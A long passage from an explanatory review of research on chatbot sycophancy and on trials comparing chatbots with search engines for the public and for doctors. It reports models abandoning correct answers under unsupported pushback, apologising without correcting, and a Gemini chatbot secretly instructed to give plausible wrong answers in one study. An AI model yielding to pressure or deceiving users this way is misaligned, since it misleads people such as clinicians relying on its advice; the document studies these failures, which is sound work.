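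Fanous and colleagues used rebuttals of increasing strength: a simple denial, a claim to expertise, an argument, and an argument with an invented citation. Simple denials produced the most corrections, and rebuttals with invented citations did the most harm. A chatbot that can't look up a citation has no direct way to tell that it is false. Experts are particularly at risk because they are likely to cite something when they disagree and may misremember what it says.

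Proposing a specific answer often sways a chatbot more than expressing doubt. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 18% of trials. According to *Not One Belief*, the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the effect on short factual questions, whatever attitude the user expresses. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that when an objection named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

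If an expert tells the model the answer she has in mind, it is more likely to recognise a correct answer, but it may also just copy her. If she asks for its reasoning first and gives her answer afterwards, she can at least compare the model's reasons before and after she revealed her view.

A good adviser should change its answer in response to a reasoned objection, but not to pressure alone. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", in which a model drops a right answer although the user has offered no new information, from "rational updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. If the pharmacist points out that the chatbot has confused trimethoprim with another antibiotic, she wants it to change its answer.

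### How a model weighs criticism against its own first answer

Both failures can occur in the same model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The researchers invented the other model, which let them set its answer and accuracy. They also controlled whether Gemma could see its first answer when it made its final choice.

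Seeing its first answer made Gemma much more likely to keep it. When the advice contradicted that answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. A second experiment, designed to rule out simple copying, used very easy questions and sometimes replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one. Gemma usually rejected the wrong answer, so it was still processing the question.

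Gemma also gave criticism too much weight. If a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 56% by Bayes' rule, so it should keep the answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as the rule implies. A drop that large would leave the model in the example about 27% sure, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only about 10% further than it should have. GPT-4o showed the same two biases.

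In an ordinary chat, the model can see its earlier answers, which should make it more likely to stick to them. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested this with questions about videos. New clues arrived over several turns and sometimes contradicted the model's latest answer. Fourteen open models repeated the refuted answer 29% to 65% of the time. Four frontier models did so 15% to 29% of the time, but even the best of them, Grok 4.3, moved to an answer that fitted the clues only 61.7% of the time.

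For three of the models, including GPT-4.1, removing or masking the earlier replies gave about the same accuracy as having the user say that an answer was wrong. This is useful because a user can remove earlier replies without knowing which ones were wrong. If the pharmacist learns something new about her patient, she could put all the facts into a new chat, which would not contain the model's old answer.

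### Apologies that change nothing

The tone of a chatbot's reply is a poor guide to whether its answer has changed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) covers 32,340 replies that 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, gave when challenged. The models apologised in 33% of replies but kept the original claim in 59% of those, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. They apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. Lee found an extreme case in the open model OLMo-2 7B, which opened 80% of its replies with a concession but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers.

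A hurried reader could easily mistake "You're right, I apologise" for a correction when the advice has not changed. It is safer to ask the model to restate its recommendation and compare it with the original.

Alnasser and colleagues also varied what the challenge was about. Models kept their advice more often than usual when the user attacked the evidence for it, and less often when the user said that the model had no right to advise. The share of replies in which a model abandoned its original claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But about 96% of first answers to the factual questions were right, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.2 would have kept wrong answers just as often.

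When users disputed health advice, 57% of chatbot replies referred them to an outside authority, often a doctor. For legal advice, the figure was 49%. A referral may help a patient, but a pharmacist who disputes a claim about methotrexate is already the kind of professional a chatbot would refer a patient to, and she still needs to know whether the claim is true.

### How training can produce both failures

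Sharma and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training on human preferences. Developers show people pairs of replies and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to build a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant will learn to agree.

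To find out whether people prefer replies that agree with the user, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, then checked which features predicted the replies people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful replies, but a reply can't be truthful and also match the user's beliefs when the user is wrong.

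The researchers then used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of several candidate replies. It picked more truthful replies when they added an explicit request for truth to the conversation. People and preference models also sometimes preferred a well-written reply that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. A rater who shares the mistake, or can't check the answer, has little reason to choose the correction.

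Training on human preferences may not be the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objected was largely absent from the base models, which had learned only to continue text, but it appeared in every version that had been trained further. That training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies before anyone optimises it for human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also compares stages of training, and its title disputes the preference explanation.

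A chatbot's refusal to back down could come from the same process. People who can't check an answer may prefer one that sounds sure, and a developer who wants less sycophancy may reward a model for sticking to its answer whether or not it is right. Lee found that adjusting the internal activity of Qwen3-4B cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Its accuracy did not change. Lee gave the model no room to reason in this test, so the trade-off may be milder in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, as sycophancy fell, "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common.

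### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish principles that bear on these disputes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, was reorganised in October 2026 around five values, as OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and another of the values is honesty and transparency. A user who disputes a right answer usually still wants the right answer, so faithfulness to her intent should mean explaining why the answer stands.

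Anthropic introduced the constitution it uses in training its Claude models in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). The document mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour instead of listing rules, and it generally puts ethics ahead of helpfulness when aims conflict. Wanting to please a user would therefore be a poor reason to endorse a false objection. But a model can follow either principle only if it can work out whether the objection is false, and Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without trying to find out.

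## Experiments comparing chatbots with search engines among the general public

The tests of disputed answers used scripted objections, but a real user may accept an answer without objecting. To see how people do in practice, researchers have randomly given some participants a chatbot and others a search engine or another older tool, then set everyone the same task. Because the assignment is random, a difference in results can't be due to the kind of people who prefer chatbots.

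### Choosing a car with GPT-3.5

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from spring 2023. In the first, 90 American online workers imagined running a delivery service and chose between two SUVs five times. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so each choice had a right answer. One group used a search engine built on Bing, and the other a tool built on GPT-3.5.

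People with the GPT-3.5 tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for the search group. They also sent fewer queries (1.9 against 2.5). Their average query contained 3.4 of the five elements of a complete one (two vehicles, two measurements and the calculation), compared with 1.8 for the search group. On the first four choices, which involved popular vehicles, people were right about 95% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 92% with the search engine, but the difference was not significant.

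The fifth choice included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomiest vehicle look like the smallest. On this choice, 93% of the search group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the GPT-3.5 group.

Of the 51 people using GPT-3.5, the 24 (47%) who received a right answer chose the right vehicle, and the 27 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong one. On this question, over-reliance was 100% and under-reliance was zero, as with Pharmacist A. None of the 27 rephrased the question or looked up a single measurement after seeing the wrong answer.

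The people who got right answers had mostly asked differently from those who got wrong ones. Among those who sent one query, most of the 23 who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while the seven who got a right one tended to use their own words. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate replies, probably because they asked for each measurement separately, and they avoided the error without knowing it existed. The GPT-3.5 and search engine groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, but the GPT-3.5 group enjoyed the experience much more (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10).

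In this experiment, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to refuse any query that referred to an earlier one, to keep the comparison with search close. Users could therefore ask new questions but could not challenge an answer.

The second experiment tested whether a warning would make people double-check the chatbot's answers. It used the older GPT-3 because that model's output included the probability it had assigned to each number. The researchers gave 120 people three choices and planned for the first reply on the last choice to contain an error. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red, and a third also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the last choice, 26% of the plain-text group were right, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

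The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again when something was wrong. Among participants who began by asking for the whole comparison, only two of the 19 who saw plain text sent a meaningful follow-up on either of the last two choices. With highlighting, five of 24 followed up on the second choice, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 followed up on the third, where the answer contained an error.

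However, asking again was unusually likely to help here, because the researchers had supplied GPT-3 with the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the last pair. A second query could therefore return the right figure. Asking again would not have helped if the model had repeated the same mistake every time. Spatharioti and colleagues also acknowledge that a low probability does not reliably indicate a wrong number.

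### Political knowledge and the meaning of a tie

The gap between the two groups in the car experiment depended on how many hard choices the researchers included. One in five was hard for GPT-3.5, and its users averaged about 86% accuracy, compared with 92% for the search group. If only 6% of the choices had been hard, and success rates on hard and easy choices had stayed the same, both groups would have averaged about 92%. The GPT-3.5 group would still have got more than half of the hard choices wrong. As with Pharmacists A and B, equal averages would not have shown this, so results need to be split by whether the advice was right.

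The best-known study to find chatbots and search equally effective comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 people after the 2024 general election and found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information. They then ran trials with 2,858 people, 1,147 of whom took part in the comparison of chatbots with search.

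Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19, then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again. 584 people used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and 563 used a search engine. On a seven-point scale, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 respectively. The chatbot group finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for the search group.

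The evidence only loosely supports the researchers' conclusion that the two tools work equally well. They estimated the benefit of researching a topic at 0.26 and the difference between the tools at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that on both sides. The true difference could be as much as half the benefit of researching a topic. The trial gives no reason to think that chatbots left people worse informed, but either tool could still have a modest advantage.

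The results also combine conversations in which the chatbot was right with any in which it was wrong. If the chatbots rarely made mistakes on these topics, people could have accepted every mistake without much effect on the average. Search engines also return misleading pages, so the tie may partly reflect different mistakes that did similar harm.

The other 1,711 participants all used GPT-4o, with no search group. For some of them, the researchers instructed the model to be persuasive or as sycophantic as possible. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed compared with ordinary GPT-4o. The number puzzle of Batista and Griffiths would suggest a larger effect. The results may differ because a chatbot has less scope to mislead when people look up separate facts than when it chooses examples that fit a user's theory. In the AI Security Institute's summary of the trials, *Do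 chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the researchers caution that the patterns may change as companies release new models.

### Medical advice that went missing

Chatbots can also fail to help because people don't use their correct answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a patient at home, such as someone with a persistent headache. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

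Between August and October 2024, three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. But people using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Their choice of action was not significantly different from the control group's, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

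| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from what people told the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Several people mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the replies they could get. A doctor taking a history knows which details matter and asks for them, but these chatbots often relied on the user to provide them.

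The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The larger loss came at the end, when participants had to decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe. In about half of the conversations where the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included no relevant conditions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

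The scoring credited any list that included a relevant condition, so a participant who copied down everything the chatbot mentioned would have scored about twice as well. Such a list would have been a poor guide to treatment, because it would also have included the wrong suggestions. The SUV buyers in the car experiment needed to doubt the tool more, whereas many participants in this trial were shown a right answer and failed to recognise it.

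The researchers accept that newer models would probably do better on the scenarios, but it is less clear how much users would benefit. A better model could ask for missing symptoms or recommend one course of action more plainly, but it can't make someone without medical knowledge good at choosing among several plausible illnesses. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so tests without real people would have missed much of the problem.

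### Checking a chatbot against a video

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) tested right and wrong advice separately, using a much newer model. The researchers asked 917 people nine questions each about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Short news videos contained all the answers. One group had only the videos, while the others could also chat with Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. For some people in the chatbot groups, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to give plausible wrong answers in the last of three rounds, and it did so more than 90% of the time.

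This trial made its comparison with watching videos, and nobody used a search engine. Unlike the other trials, it recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. The figures below are for the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes.

| Share of answers that were right | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
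| Videos and a helpful chatbot | 93% | 85% |
| Videos and a deceiving chatbot | 81% | 17% |

For people who skipped the relevant part of the video, a helpful chatbot raised accuracy by 35 points and a deceiving one lowered it by about 33. People who had watched that part were much harder to mislead. Watching may not be what protected them, because participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful and better at spotting errors anyway. Still, about 60% of answers about the longer videos in the deceiving round came from people who had not watched the relevant part, although it was only a click away.

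People rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, but a minority seemed to suspect the deceiving chatbot. For short videos, people consulted the chatbot and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of answers with the deceiving version, compared with 7.9% with the helpful one. For longer videos, the shares were 13.8% and 9.9%. The helpful chatbot also saved people time on short videos, but the deceiving one did not.

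Everyone who used the deceiving chatbot had just received two rounds of good answers from it, and reliance on the chatbot grew with each round. The experiment therefore measures how people respond when a source they have come to trust starts giving wrong answers, which is also how most errors from today's more accurate models will reach users. Most people accepted the wrong answers both when GPT-3.5 made an accidental mistake with car buyers in 2023 and when Gemini 3 Flash misled people deliberately.

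### Learning less and searching more narrowly

Some drawbacks of a ready-made answer appear even when it contains no errors. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, report seven experiments with 10,462 people on how deeply people learn from each tool. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes the first four. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend.

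The ChatGPT users spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought into their advice and felt it was less their own. People who used web search wrote longer advice with more original content, and their texts differed more from one another.

The second experiment, with 1,979 people, ruled out several possible explanations. Each person typed one query, but the researchers ignored it and showed everyone the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The summary still led to shallower learning. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, so that both came from the same company, and the AI summary again led to shallower learning.

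The difference appeared even when the summaries included live web links to their sources.

None of these outcomes measures whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Several are self-reported, and as Hedrih points out, the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. The findings matter for reliance because people need some knowledge of a subject to ask good questions about it, as Miyake and Norman's seminar showed. Someone who has read only a summary may know less that they could use to challenge an answer. A pharmacist who already knows how both drugs work would lose less by reading only a summary.

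Allu and Kagan also studied a task with no right answer, choosing a live event in New York. To make the 362 participants search seriously, they gave each one a chance of winning a ticket to the chosen event, and they measured how much money the person would accept to give up the ticket. The average was $24.97 for people with only a chat box, $27.93 for those with only filters and $30.44 for those with both. Only the difference between chat alone and both tools together was statistically significant.

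The chatbot was also slower here, unlike in the car, politics and video experiments. People spent 3.57 minutes searching with chat alone and 2.75 minutes with filters. Composing queries and waiting for replies took up 37% of chat users' time and 3% of filter users' time. Chat users also explored fewer kinds of event, covering an average of 1.10 of the three broad categories (music, sport, and arts and theatre), while filter users covered 1.87.

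Only people who began with no particular event in mind did worse with chat alone, valuing their choices $15.89 less than with filters. People looking for a specific artist, team or venue did about as well with either. A pharmacist asking about two named drugs is more like someone looking for a specific band, so she might lose little by using a chatbot. She could lose more if she didn't yet know which drug was causing a patient's symptoms and needed to see the range of possibilities.

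### Separating the answer from the conversation

These experiments can't isolate the value of questioning a chatbot. But participants couldn't hold a conversation in the first car experiment or in Melumad and Yun's experiment with identical facts, so conversation can't have caused them to accept GPT-3.5's mistake or to learn less from a summary. A single combined answer seems to be enough to make many people stop looking.

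In the political, medical and video experiments, people could reply, but they also got ready-made answers in an adviser's voice. The tie in the political trial could have occurred because the chance to ask questions helped people and the ready-made answers harmed them by about the same amount, or because neither had any effect.

Restricting people to either a chatbot or a search engine is also artificial. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Search* that people increasingly combine chatbots with ordinary search as they browse. A trial today would have to stop the search group from reading the AI summaries that its search engine shows by default.

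Most participants were online workers or other members of the public, and several tasks asked for facts they had little way of judging. Few people know how much cargo fits in a 4Runner, but a car dealer might have noticed that GPT-3.5's figure was too small for a vehicle of that size. Experts could therefore do better than these results suggest. However, Bean and colleagues cite a trial in which access to an LLM did not improve doctors' clinical reasoning either.

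The most important figure missing from these experiments is how often participants challenged an answer. Spatharioti and colleagues counted follow-up queries, but their tool did not allow objections. Møller and colleagues recorded whether people turned to the videos, which is an outside check. The political trial compared beliefs before and after research but did not report what people typed while researching. Without such counts, these experiments cannot show whether questioning affected the results.

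Among the 30 conversations from the medical trial that researchers read closely, some users steered the chatbot away from a mistake. Two others were swayed by its manner, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user appears to have deliberately withheld part of the scenario, waited for the chatbot to suggest conditions, and then used the missing details to test them. This is a better test than asking the chatbot whether it is sure, because a wrong diagnosis will often fail to fit a symptom the user had left out.

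## Trials with doctors using chatbots or their usual reference tools

Doctors should get more from a chatbot than the members of the public who saw a relevant condition and left it out of their answers. Doctors know which symptoms matter and can compare each suggestion with patients they have treated. Since late 2023, several research teams have tested this by giving clinicians written cases and varying the tools or advice they received.

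### GPT-4 alongside the usual references

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American doctors in November and December 2023, about half still in specialist training. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. A randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

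For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which tools a doctor had used. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8.

GPT-4 did much better on its own, with a median score of 92%. The researchers gave it each whole case, the questions and a prompt they had refined beforehand. It scored 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4, but the interval is wide (2 to 30 points) because the comparison used only 18 GPT-4 answers, from three attempts at each of six cases.

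Some of that lead may come from the scoring. Of the 19 points available for a case, 12 were for the findings for and against the three diagnoses. Time pressure doesn't affect how an LLM fills in a form like this, but a doctor in a hurry may get the diagnosis right and write down only half of her reasons. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of being correct, but the interval (0.7 to 2.8) is too wide to tell whether GPT-4 helped.

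### Short questions and whole cases

Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, although the tool could score 92%. In *Can GPT-4 Improve Diagnostic Reasoning?*, an article for Stanford's department of medicine, Handler (2024) explains that the doctors scored lower because many of them did not know what chatbots could do and treated GPT-4 "more like a search engine". Fourteen of the 50 had used an LLM once or never. A doctor who types a short question about the causes of a rash gets an answer about rashes in general, because the question leaves out the patient's blood results and history.

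The chat logs support this account only in part. Goh and colleagues recovered logs for 22 of the 25 doctors with GPT-4, and all 22 had used it, so the doctors were not simply ignoring the tool. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* uses interviews and chat logs from randomised trials to sort doctors by how much of a case they entered. Some pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it, some summarised it in their own words, and some wrote brief queries about topics in it. Very few used more than one approach within a case, so a doctor who began with brief queries seldom went on to enter the whole case.

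Some doctors therefore used the chatbot like a search engine, but not all did. The same mixture appears in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, in which doctors used ChatGPT to choose treatment for a patient with chest pain. Many pasted in the case or the question. Others asked what the American Heart Association recommends for a particular kind of heart attack, which they could just as well have typed into Google.

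It's also unclear from the logs whether short questions caused the low scores, because doctors chose their own approach. Those who pasted in whole cases may have differed in other ways, such as having more practice with chatbots. When Goh and colleagues compared doctors by experience, GPT-4 was associated with a gain of 5 points among those who used LLMs more than once a month, but the interval ran from −7 to 16.

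Pasting the whole case into a chatbot will probably get a doctor better advice than a six-word query would, but it doesn't test that advice.

### Treatment decisions, where GPT-4 did help

An overlapping trial had a more encouraging result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors worked through five cases between November 2023 and April 2024, again with or without GPT-4 on top of their usual resources. The questions were mainly about management, which includes choosing tests and treatments and weighing the risks and the patient's wishes.

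| | Diagnosis trial (medians) | Management trial (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50 | 92 |
| How the case appeared | All at once | In stages |
| Score with usual resources only | 74% | 35.7% |
| Score with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 43.0% |
| Score of GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Median minutes per case, without and with GPT-4 | 9.4 and 8.7 | 9.5 and 12.0 |

Access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points after adjustment (interval 2.7 to 10.2). Doctors who had access to GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone, whereas those who had access in the diagnosis trial scored far below it.

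The kind of question probably matters. A diagnosis usually has one right answer, so a doctor who accepts a different diagnosis from the chatbot has to give up her own. Management questions often have several good answers. The researchers give the example of a 2 cm nodule found by chance in a patient's lung. It might call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, or for repeated scans if the patient has only a short time to live. A doctor can add such considerations to her plan without admitting she was wrong.

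The scoring favored such additions because graders gave credit for good suggestions and took nothing off for bad ones. Longer answers scored higher, and adjusting for length cut GPT-4's benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7. That adjustment may be too large, because useful advice also gives a doctor more to write about. Adjusting for the extra time reduced the benefit only to 5.4 points. Graders separately rated possible harm and found little difference between the groups. They judged 4.2% of answers with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those without it highly likely to cause harm.

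But the kind of question can't fully explain the difference, because the management trial included some diagnostic questions, and doctors with GPT-4 did better on those too, by about 12 points. The cases in that trial unfolded in stages, which may have helped by giving doctors several natural moments to consult the chatbot. The two trials' results may also differ less than they seem to. The diagnosis trial was small, and its interval (−4 to 8 points) includes the management trial's gain of 6.5 points, so it could have missed a benefit that large.

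### A chatbot built to compare its view with the doctor's

If doctors were prompting GPT-4 badly, a better-designed chatbot might compensate. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow a fixed routine. The doctor and the chatbot each analysed the case. The chatbot then produced a table that showed who had proposed each diagnosis and criticised each one, and invited the doctor to discuss any of it. The trial involved seventy doctors between December 2024 and January 2025, and used the same cases and scoring scheme as Goh and colleagues.

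In one group, 27 doctors saw the chatbot's view before giving their own, and averaged 85%. In the other, 43 doctors answered on their own first and then revised their answers, raising their average from 75% to 82%. Those initial answers were also the baseline for the whole trial, because no separate group worked without AI. Some of the second group's improvement could therefore come from looking at the case twice.

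Everett and colleagues credit the routine for the gains, since GPT-4 alone scored about as well as it had in the earlier trial. They may be right, but other things had also changed. A member of the research team showed every doctor how to paste the whole case into the chatbot, which would have dealt with the problem of short questions even without the routine. Fewer of the doctors were new to chatbots than in the earlier trial. A third group with ordinary GPT-4 and the same demonstration would have separated the effect of the routine from the effects of these changes.

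The trial provides unusually good evidence about conversation because the researchers encouraged doctors to challenge the chatbot and kept the transcripts. In the group that answered first, 14 of the 43 doctors typed nothing beyond what the routine required, compared with only three of the 27 in the other group. All 14 still changed their answers after reading the chatbot's analysis, so it influenced them without any further prompting.

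One doctor did clearly challenge the chatbot, objecting that it had described a patient as having a fever when the case did not report one. The chatbot agreed at once, replying that the patient felt feverish but had a temperature of 99.6°F, which is below the usual threshold. The doctor could be sure of this from the temperature in the case notes. Since the objection was correct, the exchange doesn't show whether the chatbot would have resisted a mistaken one.

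Doctors who saw the chatbot's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who answered first. In the latter group's cases, the chatbot was instructed to ignore the doctors' answers when forming its own view. But in a sample of 29 of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the chatbot went first. A doctor who found her whole list confirmed would naturally feel reassured, although the chatbot may have taken the diagnoses from her.

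That order is risky too, since a doctor may fix on whatever she reads first. The chatbot's view also did not always help. Among the doctors who answered before seeing it, the score for final diagnosis and next steps rose afterwards in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

### Brain scans and ordinary internet search

The trials described so far let both groups use search engines, so they measured what a chatbot adds. *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a chatbot with searching. Six trainee radiologists, with about six months' experience of reading brain MRI scans, were given 40 difficult scans to diagnose. They used ordinary internet search for half of the scans and Perplexity, a GPT-4-based chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources, for the other half. An arrow marked the abnormality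 on each scan, and the trainees could submit up to three diagnoses.

The trainees' answers included the right diagnosis 61.4% of the time with the chatbot and 46.5% with ordinary search. They took just over seven minutes per case either way, and were no more confident with the chatbot. The trial was small, and trainees using the chatbot could still run ordinary searches. Even so, it is the clearest result in favour of a chatbot over a search engine among professionals.

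Kim and colleagues also matched the trainees' answers to what the chatbot had told them, which shows where the help got lost.

| | Trainee included the right diagnosis | Trainee did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot suggested the right diagnosis (73 cases) | 60 | 13 |
| Chatbot did not suggest it (40 cases) | 10 | 30 |

The chatbot mentioned an average of 7.6 diagnoses per case, and the trainees used 82% of the right ones they saw. Members of the public in the earlier medical trial used only about half. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results fit the idea that training helps people recognise a right answer among several.

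Participants sent only 2.1 queries per case, and nearly two-thirds of all queries asked for possible diagnoses. Some of the rest asked for sample images to compare with the scan, which is a sensible independent check when it works, but one request for images of PML, a brain disease, returned pictures of the Indian prime minister. A trainee liked being able to ask follow-up questions without repeating the context, but the conversation was useful mostly as a more convenient way of searching.

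Expertise also mattered in what the trainees told the chatbot. In 9% of cases, they gave it inaccurate information, for instance by asking about shrinkage of the whole brain when only one structure had shrunk. A trainee who left out the age of a patient with an inherited movement disorder got misleading suggestions about Parkinson's disease. The chatbot itself made false statements in 11.5% of cases, mostly about what a disease looks like on a scan.

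Brief training may help doctors use chatbots. *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* describes a second study of brain scans, from spring 2024, in which radiology trainees used ordinary search, then Perplexity with no instruction, and then Perplexity after a ten-minute tutorial. They performed better after the tutorial, but by then they had also had more practice.

### Sound and deliberately flawed advice

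Unlike these trials, one in Pakistan controlled when the chatbot was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who should have been hard to fool, because they had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from GPT-4o.

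Half of the doctors could see GPT-4o's original recommendations. The other half could see a version in which the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

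Those averages cover all six cases, including three in which every doctor received sound advice. If the doctors given flawed advice on the other three cases did as well as their colleagues on the sound ones, their loss on the flawed ones would be about twice the average, or 28 points on the overall score and 37 on the first-choice diagnosis.

The doctors could choose whether to read the recommendations, and about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The course had taught them that such errors occur, but this general knowledge did not let them identify which three recommendations to distrust. To do that, they needed knowledge of the particular disease or time to look it up. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice would have.

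In a more recent pilot, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine doctors each read 21 short cases. Every case came with a diagnosis and recommendation written by GPT-4, which were right in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected the advice, rated their trust, and then received feedback and points. Because the pilot recorded a decision on every piece of advice, it is possible to calculate how often participants accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice.

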